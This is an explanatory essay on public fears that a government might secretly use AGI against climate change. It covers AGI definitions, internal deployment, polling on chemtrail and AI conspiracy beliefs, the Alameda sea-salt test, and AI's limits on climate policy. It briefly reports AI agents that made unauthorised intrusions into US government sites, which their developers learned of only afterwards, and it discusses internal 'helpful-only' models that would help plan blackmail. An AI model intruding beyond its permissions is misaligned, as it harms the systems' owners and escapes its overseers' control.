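# Secret AGI deployment to solve climate change: public fears, and the case for and against acting alone

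## What would it mean to deploy AGI secretly against climate change?

Secretly deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI) against climate change would mean that a government used an AI system roughly as capable as skilled people at nearly all mental work to address global warming, and told the public nothing about it. The policy is hypothetical, but some people fear that a government will adopt it or already has. Their fear combines two subjects, powerful AI and secret tampering with the climate, that have separate histories and separate research. Research on one is of little help in understanding the other.

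Most climate policy is mitigation, which means cutting emissions of carbon dioxide and other heat-trapping gases, or removing carbon dioxide from the air. It is slow because it means replacing power stations, furnaces, vehicles and farming methods in every large economy. Solar geoengineering would instead reflect a little sunlight back to space, either with fine particles in the stratosphere (the calm layer of air above the weather) or with sea-salt spray that brightens low clouds over the ocean. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, particles formed from its sulphur cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. Solar geoengineering would not remove carbon dioxide, so the sea would go on turning more acidic, and if the operator stopped suddenly, most of the warming it had offset would return within a decade or two.

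The appeal of a shortcut is easy to understand. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations report projecting that the world will overshoot the 1.5-degree target of the 2015 Paris agreement and could reach 2.8 degrees of warming by the end of the century.

### What counts as AGI

AGI here means an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, though others define it differently. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could do essentially any job that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg independently coined the same term in 2001.

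Later definitions differ mostly in what they measure AI against. A common one in expert surveys, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) takes from Müller and Bostrom, is a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and tries to measure how close AI systems are to it. It divides cognition into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and tests AI systems in each with versions of the tests psychologists give people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with the largest gap in long-term memory. Newer models have since overtaken both.

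Companies have their own definitions. OpenAI defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", though its chief executive, Sam Altman, has also called AGI "not a super useful term". Both remarks appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of about 80 officials, academics and industry people at the US Capitol in September 2025. There is some reason to distrust companies' definitions, because, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out, firms tend to include the features of their own latest models.

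Speakers at the Capitol meeting preferred to define AGI by what a system could do. One described mental labour in bulk, limited only by computing power. Another wanted a system able to "automate the process of automation", meaning one that speeds up AI research itself, and a third spoke of "deception machines" that would leave governments and armies in lasting confusion. These definitions are more useful for considering a secret climate programme, because a system's poor long-term memory may matter little to a government that wants a cheaper way to make cement. A system could do much of what people fear and still fail some tests for AGI, so disputes over whether a given model "is AGI" are less informative than they seem.

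Superintelligence, a step beyond AGI, is an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly every field. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) repeats the usual account of how it might arise, in which an AGI builds a better AI, which builds a still better one, until nobody can keep up with the pace of change. This process is called recursive self-improvement. The fear of secret AGI deployment against climate change does not require superintelligence, although its more extreme versions assume it.

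### Deployment behind closed doors

Deploying an AI system means putting it to real use, whether or not the public ever gets access to it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that build them. They define internal deployment as making a system available for use "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish internal deployment from development because an internally deployed system is already doing tasks that somebody values, though only inside the organisation that created it.

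Both definitions are written for companies. A government that bought or seized a company's system would not be its developer, so here internal deployment has to cover use inside whatever body holds the system. Stix and colleagues note in a footnote that companies may merge with government projects or undergo a soft nationalisation, and that many of the same concerns would remain.

An internal system can also differ from the public product. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which companies design to comply with any request and use for research. Such a version would, by design, help plan a blackmail campaign, which a public chatbot will usually refuse to do. Kwon and Casper also say that internal systems can have permissions no customer gets, such as running code on company servers, launching training runs and calling on other AI systems.

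### Secret, unilateral, without consent

Secrecy, unilateral action and lack of consent are easy to confuse. A deployment is secret when the actor responsible hides its existence or purpose from the public. It is unilateral when one actor makes the decision although it will affect many others. It lacks consent when neither the people affected nor anyone entitled to speak for them has agreed. Each can occur without the other two, and none of them requires AI.

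Drug testers in sport keep the timing of their visits secret, but athletes accept such tests as a condition of competing, and sports bodies and governments settled the rules together. The tests therefore involve secrecy without one party acting alone or without consent. In May 2000 the United States stopped deliberately degrading the GPS signal open to civilians. It decided alone for users all over the world, but it announced the change, and civilian users had wanted it for years, which is about as close to consent as a worldwide public gets. By contrast, at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, fourteen governments openly agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler had a seat.

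The feared deployment has all three properties, and removing one would not remove the others. A government that published its programme would end the secrecy but still be deciding for everybody else. Ten governments could act together, and so not unilaterally, while keeping their programme just as secret.

### A government with an unreleased AGI

Suppose a government holds an AGI that it has not released. Its officials believe, sincerely, that mitigation is going too slowly. They can put the system to four uses:

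1. Discovery. The system looks for new technology, such as a cheaper battery or a way of making steel without coal. Officials could pass the results to industry without explaining where they came from.
2. Persuasion. The system writes and places messages in favour of, say, a carbon tax, fitted to each reader, at home and in other countries. Readers do not know who is addressing them.
3. Coercion. The system gives the government a hold over other states or firms, for instance by breaking into the controls of foreign coal plants, and the government threatens to use it.
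4. Solar geoengineering. The system designs the particles, plans the flights and adjusts the dose as satellite readings come in.

"Deployment" can cover very different actions, whether or not they would work. People can choose whether to buy a better battery, but they cannot opt out of reduced sunlight. Solar geoengineering also relies on different evidence from the other approaches. People could attempt it with aircraft and sulphur, without AGI, and what is known about its effects comes from climate science. What an AGI would add to discovery, persuasion and coercion is a question for AI research.

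### Five claims joined by "and"

The fear sounds like a single belief but contains five: that an AGI exists or soon will, that a government controls it, that the government aims it at climate change, that it does not tell the public, and that the effects are large. The probability of the whole is a product,

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × …

and so on to the fifth. Someone who gave every link an even chance, once the earlier ones hold, would end at 1 in 32, or about 3%. Those inputs are only an illustration. The links can also support one another, since a government that had quietly taken over an AGI would probably stay quiet about what it did next. But the whole can never be more probable than the least probable of the five.

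Claims about whether AGI exists have changed quickly. In February 2026, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reported that most experts classed ChatGPT, along with Siri and Alexa, as narrow AI, which performs a single function well. In September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

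OpenAI published a system card, or safety report, with its entry, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the blogger thezvi quotes the card as calling it the first model OpenAI has released externally that meets the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. The model also meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the earlier Astra, this means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This capability is directly relevant to coercion in the example above.

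AI companies use their models internally before releasing them to the public, and at least one, OpenAI, says so openly. Thezvi notes that OpenAI had been using the 6.2 models inside the company, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment. For the earlier Astra, OpenAI described an alignment evaluation (a check on whether the model behaves as intended) that could block internal use.

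Hattiangadi and colleagues, writing that same November, call the expectation of imminent AGI baseless. They argue that progress depends on model design, hardware, data and training environments, any of which could become a bottleneck. They add that nobody can give a precise route to AGI, and that AI systems' ability to write and debug code does not show that they will find one themselves. This is a fair warning against confident dates, but it does not support their further conclusion that the chance of an AI catastrophe must be minuscule. Not knowing the route makes AGI's arrival date more uncertain, which is not enough by itself to bring the chance of catastrophe close to zero.

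The evidence for government control is weaker. The models above all belong to companies, and participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting attributed the gains from advanced AI more to private incentives than to any coordinated state strategy. Many were sceptical of a "Manhattan Project for AI", and they thought the US government lacked the institutional capacity to respond to more general and autonomous systems. They were discussing only the United States, a year before the latest models. A government could still gain control of AGI through the merger or soft nationalisation that Stix and colleagues mention, which would be faster than building its own.

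The hope that AGI will solve the climate crisis is public. Hattiangadi and colleagues attribute it to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, among others. But the internal uses of AI that Kwon and Casper list do not include climate work. They are writing software, automating AI research, moderating content and analysing what users do. Stix and colleagues explain that whoever automates AI research first pulls further ahead of everyone else, so the first job for a very capable system is likely to be building its successor. This may make the climate worse in the meantime, because AI's energy demand is heading for 3 percent of global consumption by 2030, according to figures that Hattiangadi and colleagues cite, and fossil fuels will probably meet most of the increase.

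The claim of silence is the easiest to imagine. Stix and colleagues think a growing number of advanced systems will probably work only inside their companies, possibly for as long as they are in use, because openness helps competitors. A state with a classified project would have further reasons for secrecy. The size of the effects depends on which of the four uses the government chooses. For example, a hidden system that trimmed losses on a national power grid would satisfy the other four claims but would frighten hardly anyone.

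### Whether it has ever happened

A brief news search turned up no documented case of a government secretly using AGI against climate change, so anyone who claims it is happening now still needs to provide some evidence. The less visible such a deployment would be, the less this lack of reports counts against the possibility.

Suppose a search would find traces of a real deployment with probability *t* and would never find false ones. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds of a deployment by 1 − *t*. The odds fall by 90% if *t* is 0.9, but by only 10% if *t* is 0.1. A brief search has a lower *t* than a thorough one, so finding nothing lowers the odds less.

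For AI used inside an organisation, *t* is small. People learn about a public release through user reports, outside researchers, journalists and rival firms. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment generates no such signals, and that information gets out only when the company chooses to disclose it. Even the organisation running the AI may learn late what it has done. Conger, Swanson and Kang, in *OpenAI's systems meddled with US government sites after going rogue* (2026), reported that AI developers had learned of their agents' unauthorised intrusions only afterwards. For a laboratory discovery or a quiet persuasion campaign, *t* could stay low for years. It should be higher for solar geoengineering on a scale that cools the planet, because that takes aircraft, crews and a great tonnage of material, and many countries already monitor the sky with instruments.

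## How common is the fear, and what feeds it?

A brief search found no survey that asks people whether they fear, or already believe, that a government is secretly using AGI against climate change. Pollsters have asked about climate and AI separately, mostly in the United States. The climate questions are closer to this fear because several describe a government programme as already running.

### Belief that a climate programme is already running

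Buck, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States*, discussed solar geoengineering with 64 local experts and ten focus groups, then surveyed 3,076 people in September 2024. They asked respondents whether the US government is currently using aeroplanes to put chemicals into the air to counteract global warming. One in five said this was true (about 8% completely and 12.5% somewhat), half were unsure, and fewer than a third thought it false.

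Agreeing with a statement supplied by a pollster is a weak kind of belief. Earlier in the same questionnaire, Buck and colleagues had described solar geoengineering and asked for the first thing that came to mind. Only 41 people, or 1.3%, mentioned chemtrails (the false belief that planes secretly spray harmful chemicals) or anything like them. Far more wrote that the idea was dangerous, or that nobody should play God. Most people give only one association, so the 1.3% figure undercounts believers, but it is probably a better guide than the agreement figure to how many people have the worry in mind before anyone prompts them.

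The one-in-five figure is also only roughly national, because Buck and colleagues recruited extra people in Alaska, West Virginia, Maine, Oklahoma and north-eastern California. These people make up 35% of the sample, and the published percentages count every participant equally. Most of these places lean conservative, which may have raised the figure a little, since conservatives were more likely to believe in the programme.

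The question also leaves out secrecy. Someone who half remembered a news story about geoengineering research could answer "somewhat true" without suspecting anybody of hiding anything. Surveys on chemtrails do usually mention secrecy, by asking people whether the government has a secret programme that uses aeroplanes to put harmful chemicals into the air. Mercer and colleagues put this question to people in the United States, Canada and Britain in 2010. *Solar geoengineering and the chemtrails conspiracy on social media* (Tingley and Wagner, 2017) reported the answers of 1,000 Americans in autumn 2016, and Buck and colleagues asked the question again in 2024, just before their question on global warming.

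| Survey | Programme described as | Completely true | Partly or somewhat true | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercer and colleagues, 2010 | Secret and harmful | 2.6% | 14% | not reported here |
| Tingley and Wagner, 2016 | Secret and harmful | 9% | 19% | 25% |
| Buck and colleagues, 2024 | Secret and harmful | 9.9% | 10.3% | 38.9% |
| Buck and colleagues, 2024 | Meant to counteract global warming | 8.1% | 12.5% | 49.6% |

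Buck and colleagues' headline figure is not directly comparable with the older surveys because it comes from the global warming question, which leaves out the secrecy and harm in the chemtrails question and adds a motive. On the chemtrails question, total belief rose from about 17% in 2010 to 28% in 2016, then fell to 20% in 2024, while the share who were certain stayed close to 10% after 2016.

Even that comparison is rough. The 2010 survey covered three countries, and Tingley and Wagner's respondents had just spent ten minutes answering questions about solar geoengineering, which may have made a secret programme sound more plausible. When Tingley and Wagner pressed unsure respondents for a best guess, total belief rose from 28% to 39%, about as much as it had risen over the previous six years. None of this is good evidence that belief has grown since 2016, though more people now say they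 are unsure.

Polls that ask looser questions find higher levels of agreement. *‘Chemtrails’? 60% Support Laws to Ban ‘Weather Modification’*, published by Rasmussen Reports in May 2025, found that 44% of likely US voters thought it likely that government agencies had been secretly releasing chemicals into the atmosphere. It is the only one of these polls to combine secrecy with geoengineering. However, "likely" is an easier test than "true", and the published wording covers "geoengineering and weather modification activities" together. Weather modification includes cloud seeding, which several American states do openly to increase rain or snow. Some people in Buck and colleagues' focus groups also conflated the two, and blamed cloud seeding for floods in Dubai.

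### Who believes it

Buck and colleagues used regression to see which traits went with belief in the global warming programme, holding the other traits constant. Conservative ideology had the strongest association, with a rise of one standard deviation in conservatism going with a rise of 0.23 standard deviations in belief. The importance of religion came second, at 0.12. Younger people, women, and people with less education or lower incomes were also somewhat more likely to believe. All the traits together explained only 13% of the variation in belief, so they are a poor guide to any one person's answer.

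The coding makes these results harder to interpret. Buck and colleagues treated "unsure" as the midpoint of a five-point scale from "completely false" to "completely true". Half the sample answered "unsure", so a trait could appear to predict belief only because people who have it say "unsure" where others say "false".

Politics seems to matter more than it once did. Tingley and Wagner found no significant difference by party in 2016, although a small difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 1,000. In spring 2025 the Carsey School of Public Policy at the University of New Hampshire asked 1,134 American adults about a related claim, that the government can control hurricanes. Trump voters were almost three times as likely as Harris voters to agree. Non-voters and supporters of minor candidates were also more likely to agree than Harris voters, so party loyalty cannot fully explain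 the belief.

In the Carsey survey, respondents who would turn to social media for scientific information were around three times as likely to accept each of six conspiracy claims. Those who would ask an AI chatbot showed a similar but weaker tendency. The link with social media held after adjusting for age, education and politics, but it could run in either direction, because people who already distrust scientists have a reason to look elsewhere.

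Of Buck and colleagues' respondents, 43.7% opposed further research into solar geoengineering and 32.6% supported it. Those who believed in a current programme supported research less, but adding that belief to the regression explained only about one more percentage point of the variation in support, and adding belief in chemtrails explained three. Even if all of the 20.6% who believed in the programme had opposed research, more than half of the opponents would still have been people who did not believe in it.

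The survey itself may have caused some of that opposition. Before answering, respondents read a short description that mentioned possible harm to the ozone layer, farming and rainfall. Buck and colleagues accept that this may have lowered support, and they warn against concluding that the public has simply turned against research since earlier, more favorable surveys.

### Misinformation or environmental worry?

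Buck and colleagues prefer the term "para-environmentalism" for such beliefs, which are commonly seen as misinformation to be corrected with facts. The term refers to ideas that lack empirical support but grow out of old environmental concerns about chemicals, industrial technology and badly regulated companies. These ideas circulate outside environmental organisations, often among people who would not call themselves environmentalists.

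Their interviews help explain this. A Californian who worked for a nonprofit described finding aluminium, barium and lead in snow samples and blamed jet fuel, which the interviewee thought was causing the warming usually attributed to greenhouse gases. The same person had noticed fewer birds and bees and a quiet forest. In West Virginia, a focus group participant moved from spraying to household recycling, saying that people dutifully sort it but it all goes to the same landfill. The claims about spraying are false, but the recycling complaint is an ordinary objection to authorities whose work the public cannot see or check, and environmental groups often make similar complaints.

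The survey gives this reading less support. Buck and colleagues asked people how concerned about the environment they considered themselves, and the answers had almost no relation to belief in the programme (a coefficient of −0.01). If the belief were a form of environmental concern, one might expect believers to report more such concern than others do. Buck and colleagues' definition does allow for believers who reject the environmentalist label, but a definition that allows for either result is hard to test. The survey does count against a cruder stereotype, since believers were no less concerned about the environment and no less interested in science than everyone else.

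How officials respond depends on which reading they accept. Buck and colleagues recommend warning people who are undecided about false claims in advance and giving them accurate information straight away. They think correction alone would probably backfire with people who already believe the claims, because those who complain that elites manipulate things would see it as more manipulation. For this group, they recommend conversations in which experts answer questions and people can raise wider concerns about power.

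The same questionnaire included an item even closer to the political side of the fear, on whether net-zero policies are part of an elite plan to use climate change to justify more government control over everyday life. Buck and colleagues' paper reports only the answers on solar geoengineering, so it gives no figure for that item.

### Fear of AI, and trust in those who use it

Many Americans thought human-level AI had arrived well before the companies claimed it. For *What does the public think about AI?* (2023), Dupont, Wride and colleagues polled 2,052 US adults for the research firm Public First in March 2023, during the fortnight when OpenAI released GPT-4, which was itself far from human level. The share who thought a human-level AI already existed was 28% in their summary but 21% in their main text, and they do not explain the difference.

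That poll is now mainly of historical interest. In a later survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that half of Americans expected expert-level AI to be developed with minimal safeguards, and 49% expected expert-level AI within two years. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so independent replication would be useful. Still, the figures suggest that many people find it quite easy to accept the first of the fear's five claims, that an AGI exists or soon will.

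Anxiety about AI is widespread and seems to be growing. Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,397 US adults in March 2026 for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Eighty percent were very or somewhat concerned about AI, and 55% expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% eleven months earlier. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40.3% of Americans saw generative AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 23% saw it as that risky for themselves.

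Trust in a government's own use of AI is harder to measure, because pollsters more often ask about AI in general or about companies. In the nearest questions, from Quinnipiac University, 51% opposed letting the military use AI to choose targets, while opinion on military surveillance split almost evenly. In the 2023 poll, Dupont and colleagues found that only 14% were comfortable with an AI deciding how to spend government money, compared with 37% for detecting welfare fraud. People seem more willing to let a government use AI to check on others than to let AI set the government's priorities, which a secret climate programme would involve.

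In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. That does not suggest that the public mainly fears government control of AI, although people can want stricter rules and still distrust those who would write them. The complaint about secrecy in the same poll was about businesses, with 76% saying they were not open enough about how they used AI.

Psychologists have studied a closer parallel to this fear in conspiracy theories that the authorities will use AI to oppress humanity, or that AI itself will oppress it. *Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 1,897 participants in total. In a survey, people who saw AI as more autonomous and less interdependent with humans were more inclined to believe such theories. Two experiments of 400 people each then varied how autonomous and interdependent AI appeared,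 and greater autonomy and lower interdependence both increased conspiracy beliefs. The researchers repeated the first experiment in the United States and China, with similar results. In most cases, the effect seemed to arise because people saw AI as a threat to society.

If this is right, each announcement that a model can work longer without supervision may make theories about AI oppression a little more believable, regardless of what governments are doing. The experiments explain how such beliefs can rise but do not measure how common they are.

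Neither does the scale that Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Future*, developed to measure AI conspiracy beliefs. They tested it on 788 people in Turkey, recruited online, with an average age of 25. One of its five parts, "Global Control", covers fears about who would rule a world run by AI. One statement they drafted for the scale described a handful of people holding the real power behind such a world. Participants scored lower on Global Control than on any other part, although their average was still above the midpoint. The scale as a whole correlated more strongly with anxiety about AI taking jobs (0.65) than with general belief in conspiracies (0.51), so a good deal of what it measures may be ordinary worry about AI rather than conspiracy belief.

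### How many people could hold both beliefs?

The polls allow a rough check on how many people might believe in the whole story. If a share *a* of the public holds one belief and a share *b* holds another, the share holding both must satisfy

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ share holding both ≤ min(*a*, *b*).

If 21% of people believe a climate programme is under way and 28% believe human-level AI already exists, between 0% and 21% believe both. The share would be about 6% if the beliefs were unrelated. The two figures come from different samples taken eighteen months apart, and people who hold both beliefs may not connect them. The calculation also covers only the version of the fear that involves chemicals in the sky. It leaves out people who worry about secret AI persuasion but don't believe in the climate programme, and people who expect trouble only in the future.

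The overlap could be larger or smaller than chance would produce. Lin and colleagues found that people who scored high on Global Control also tended to believe in other conspiracies, which would increase the overlap. Politics may reduce it, because conservatives were more likely to believe in the climate programme, while 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans told Quinnipiac University that they were very concerned about AI. An inexpensive survey that asked the same people both questions would settle the matter.

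### Suspicion of official silence

The most widely shared part of the fear may be the expectation that governments hide things. In August 2026, Gallup found that 78% of Americans thought their government knew more about UFOs than it was telling the public, up from 68% in 2019. When the Carsey School of Public Policy asked in 2025 whether governments were hiding evidence of UFOs and alien visitors, only 38% agreed. The polls are a year apart, but the wording probably explains much of the gap, because more people will agree that officials are withholding something than will agree on what it is.

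Real documents have supplied some of the fear's details. Tingley and Wagner trace the chemtrails story to a 1999 online essay that cited a genuine 1996 US Air Force paper on proposals for modifying the weather. They also analysed more than five million social media posts about geoengineering and related terms from May 2008 to May 2017, and classified 61% as spreading the chemtrails theory. Bursts of posting followed events such as a National Academy of Sciences report in 2015 and the launch of Harvard's solar geoengineering programme in 2017. Both events were public, but in 2024 a group of researchers tried keeping quiet about their work.

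### The test at Alameda

On 2 April 2024, a team led by the University of Washington began spraying sea-salt particles from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. Scientific American's *Geoengineering Test Quietly Launches Salt Crystals into Atmosphere* described it as the first outdoor test in the United States aimed at limiting warming by increasing cloud cover. The team wanted to see what particles the sprayer produced. It worked with SilverLining, which promotes research into solar geoengineering, and the nonprofit SRI International.

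The test was only partly secret. The team had filed a weather modification form with federal regulators, museum visitors could watch, and the New York Times and a local newspaper had exclusive access to the launch. But the organisers had kept the details quiet beforehand because they feared critics would try to stop them. Shuchi Talati, who runs a nonprofit that works to include developing countries in decisions on solar geoengineering, heard about the test when a reporter called her. She noted that it complied with all current regulations.

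Nobody had told the city about the experiment, and the mayor, Marilyn Ezzy Ashcraft, learned of it from the New York Times. Officials halted it in May, complaining of the secrecy and a breach of the museum's lease. The team had planned to run it for months, but it had lasted about 20 minutes. In June the council voted unanimously to stop it from resuming.

The larger controversy came a year later, when Politico's E&E News obtained more than 400 documents from the university through an open records request. Hiar (2025) reported in *Researchers quietly planned a major test to dim sunlight, records show* that before the Alameda test began, the researchers had been discussing a far bigger one with donors and consultants. It would have produced clouds over 3,900 square miles of ocean, an area larger than Puerto Rico, off the west coast of North America, Chile or south-central Africa. According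 to a 2023 research plan, the second test would go ahead only if the first succeeded, and the changes in the clouds would be "readily detectable from space". The two tests together would have cost between $10 million and $20 million.

Private donors paid for most of the work, but federal agencies knew about it. By 2021 the programme had received $1 million from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the Department of Energy for computer modelling. A draft report to donors mentioned sharing the Alameda science plan with colleagues at both agencies, and the team hoped to borrow government ships and aircraft for the ocean test. The Department of Energy told Hiar that it had funded research on how particles affect clouds but had not supported releasing any.

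Some of the messages were about what to tell people. Before a meeting with museum officials in August 2023, one team member proposed getting help with an air quality review first and advised, "I'd avoid scaring them overly." In November, before a National Public Radio reporter visited, a communications strategist for SilverLining told the team in bold, underlined text not to mention the Alameda study. The instruction may have had little effect, since the broadcaster said after the article appeared that the researchers had discussed the study with its reporter, who covered it five months later. In May 2024, as the controversy grew, someone suggested paying the museum to close while the sprayer ran, and a colleague warned that closing it might make matters worse.

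Sarah Doherty, who directs the university's programme, gave her fullest reply in SRM360's *New Details Emerge on Cancelled Outdoor SRM Experiment in Alameda* (2025), a collection of responses on an information site about solar geoengineering. She admitted that the team had been too cautious and had waited too long to tell the public, but "categorically" denied that it had ever been working toward the large experiment. She said the descriptions of big ocean tests were theoretical and drew on published papers, some older than the programme, and that Hiar had wrongly linked them to unrelated meetings with funders and agencies about better observations of the atmosphere.

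Her denial is hard to reconcile with the plan as Hiar describes it. The plan included a budget, made the ocean test depend on Alameda, and was part of a funding request to a charity, the Quadrature Climate Foundation. That goes beyond describing a hypothetical study, although funding requests can include work that never starts, and Hiar found nothing to show whether the team still intended to go ahead. Doherty's claim that the idea itself was no secret is more plausible, since scientists could read about possible ocean tests in journals. But the people of Alameda were unlikely to read about them there, and nobody had told them that the sprayer on the Hornet might be a first step.

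Other researchers mostly criticised how the test was handled. Sikina Jinnah of the University of California, Santa Cruz, called the failure to consult people in Alameda "a serious misstep". She had advised Harvard's outdoor experiment, which its organisers called off in Sweden after Indigenous groups and environmentalists objected. Shaun Fitzgerald, who directs the Centre for Climate Repair at Cambridge, told SRM360 that he too had learned of the test from the news. He contrasted it with work on the Great Barrier Reef and in northern Canada, where local and Indigenous people take part in the research. David Keith, who had helped to lead the Harvard experiment, argued instead that scientists will not study anything controversial if they must first win broad agreement.

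Daniele Visioni, an atmospheric scientist at Cornell, thought that even the larger test probably wouldn't have altered weather patterns. But he thought it was unwise to keep the plans so secret, and he distinguished between what the rules required of the team and what would have earned public trust.

The Alameda test cannot have created the belief in secret spraying, because about as many Americans were certain of chemtrails in 2016 as in September 2024, five months after the sprayer ran. The test may matter more to the large group who are unsure, but Buck and colleagues did not ask whether their respondents had heard of it. Scientists working on ways to cool the planet withheld the test from the city where it took place, and the plans for a larger one came out through a records request. People can truthfully point to both facts, but anyone who cites Alameda as proof of a secret government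 programme is wrong about who ran the test and what it could do to the climate. AI had no part in it.

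## Could AGI solve climate change, and could the work stay secret?

AI company leaders tend to promise new science and plentiful energy, and say less about the climate itself. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, presented his company's scientific work as a way towards curing diseases and finding new energy sources, according to Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026). He also thought the industry was doing too little such work. In November, Sam Altman told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that he hoped AI would bring "a net gain for energy availability in the world", according to The National's *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026). A month later he predicted that OpenAI's next models would help people "discover new science", according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

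A country can get more energy by pumping more gas, so more energy does not necessarily lead to less warming. Altman's remarks followed a deal between OpenAI, the technology group G42 and Adnoc, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, to use OpenAI's most advanced models on the energy industry's hardest problems.

According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt dismissed AI's harm to the climate because humans are not set up to coordinate on climate change anyway. By its account, he argued that the world should build more data centres because AGI has the best chance of solving the problem in the long run.

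The institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It complains that people promoting earlier technical fixes at least had to show how the technology would work, whereas those who promise AGI only have to say that everything will change. That is a fair complaint about Schmidt's argument. If the problem is that countries cannot coordinate, he needs to explain how a more intelligent machine would get them to, and the institute's account of his argument includes no such explanation. AGI could still be useful even if he has not explained how.

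Hattiangadi and colleagues see little reason to expect an AGI that could solve the climate crisis before it is too late. They say that even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe requires cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 18% before the end of the decade. They consider the race to build an AGI a more immediate danger than AGI itself, because the extra fossil fuel burned in that race could bring irreversible climate change closer. Time would still be a problem if an AGI arrived tomorrow, because most of the delay in climate policy comes after the research is finished.

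### Knowledge, construction and agreement

To stop using fossil fuels, people need to know what to replace them with, build the replacements, and reach enough political agreement to pay for it all. Greater intelligence would help most with the first of these.

*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that almost half of the emissions cuts needed for net zero by 2050 will come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. AI is already helping to develop such technologies. GNoME, a Google DeepMind tool, has identified more than 2 million theoretical crystal structures, over 45 times the number previously known, and some may be useful in batteries or solar panels. Because the structures are theoretical, chemists still have to make each crystal, test it and find a cheap way to produce it. The agency's estimate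 also implies that slightly more than half of the cuts can come from technology that is already available, where a lack of discoveries is not the obstacle.

Speaking in Abu Dhabi about the power supply for AI, Altman conceded that construction is a problem. He said costs could fall in almost every way, except that "atoms are still atoms", and when someone asked what challenge he faced that day, he answered "Energy". OpenAI is still short of electricity even though it can use its own best models. A government trying to replace its power stations would have the same difficulty on a larger scale. AI can speed up design and planning, and robots may one day do much of the building, but steel, cables and concrete still take time to make and move.

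A lack of finance also delays construction. Stern and colleagues note that Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources but received less than 2% of clean energy investment in 2023. They suggest that AI could help by better estimating the risks of clean energy projects, since lenders with little information tend to assume the worst. Better estimates might make loans cheaper, though people would still have to decide to lend.

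Agreement is the hardest of the three to achieve through intelligence. An AGI could draft a better treaty or find a bargain that negotiators had missed. But a mining region that expects to lose its jobs has a real reason to object, and better advice would not remove it. A government would still have to compensate people, change their minds or overrule them.

A simple sum shows how little faster research can do alone. Suppose that replacing a country's coal plants takes 5 years of research, then 10 of political argument, then 20 of construction. If AI makes the research *s* times faster, the total time in years is

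*T* = 5/*s* + 10 + 20.

With instant research, *T* falls from 35 years to 30, a saving of 14%. These durations are only illustrative, and the stages overlap in practice. An optimist's best reply is that a discovery can also shorten the political argument. Solar panels became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s, and governments that could never agree on a carbon tax bought them anyway. An AGI that made clean steel cheaper than dirty steel would remove much of the political dispute over steel, although someone would still have to build the steelworks.

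### Emissions saved and electricity used

Stern and colleagues estimate that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035 (London School of Economics, *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually*). The world emits a little under 60 billion tonnes a year, so the saving would be between 5% and 10%.

The estimate covers only power, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles, which produce nearly half of all emissions. For each sector, Stern and colleagues asked how far AI could make low-carbon products cheaper, more attractive or easier to get. They assumed that sales would follow an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first and then rapidly, as they have for similar technologies. In power, the emissions cuts come from better forecasts of supply and demand and better control of equipment such as home batteries. In food, they come from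 better-tasting plant-based and other alternative proteins, and in transport, from shared vehicles and cheaper batteries.

Two omissions make the figure look better than it should. Stern and colleagues leave out rebound effects, in which efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it. Nordgren (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and climate change*, gives the example of more efficient cars, which may lead people to drive more, wear out more tyres and visit more hotels and restaurants. Stern and colleagues also leave out any use of AI in high-emission activities, so their figure would not include the added emissions if a deal like OpenAI's with Adnoc led to more oil production. However, they also ignore savings that might spread from these three sectors to the rest of the economy, which could make the figure too low.

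The transport figure is the least certain. Stern and colleagues count shared mobility as an emissions saving, but Nordgren reports that a well-known assessment by Rolnick and colleagues classed it as uncertain, because it might draw people away from public transport as well as out of their own cars.

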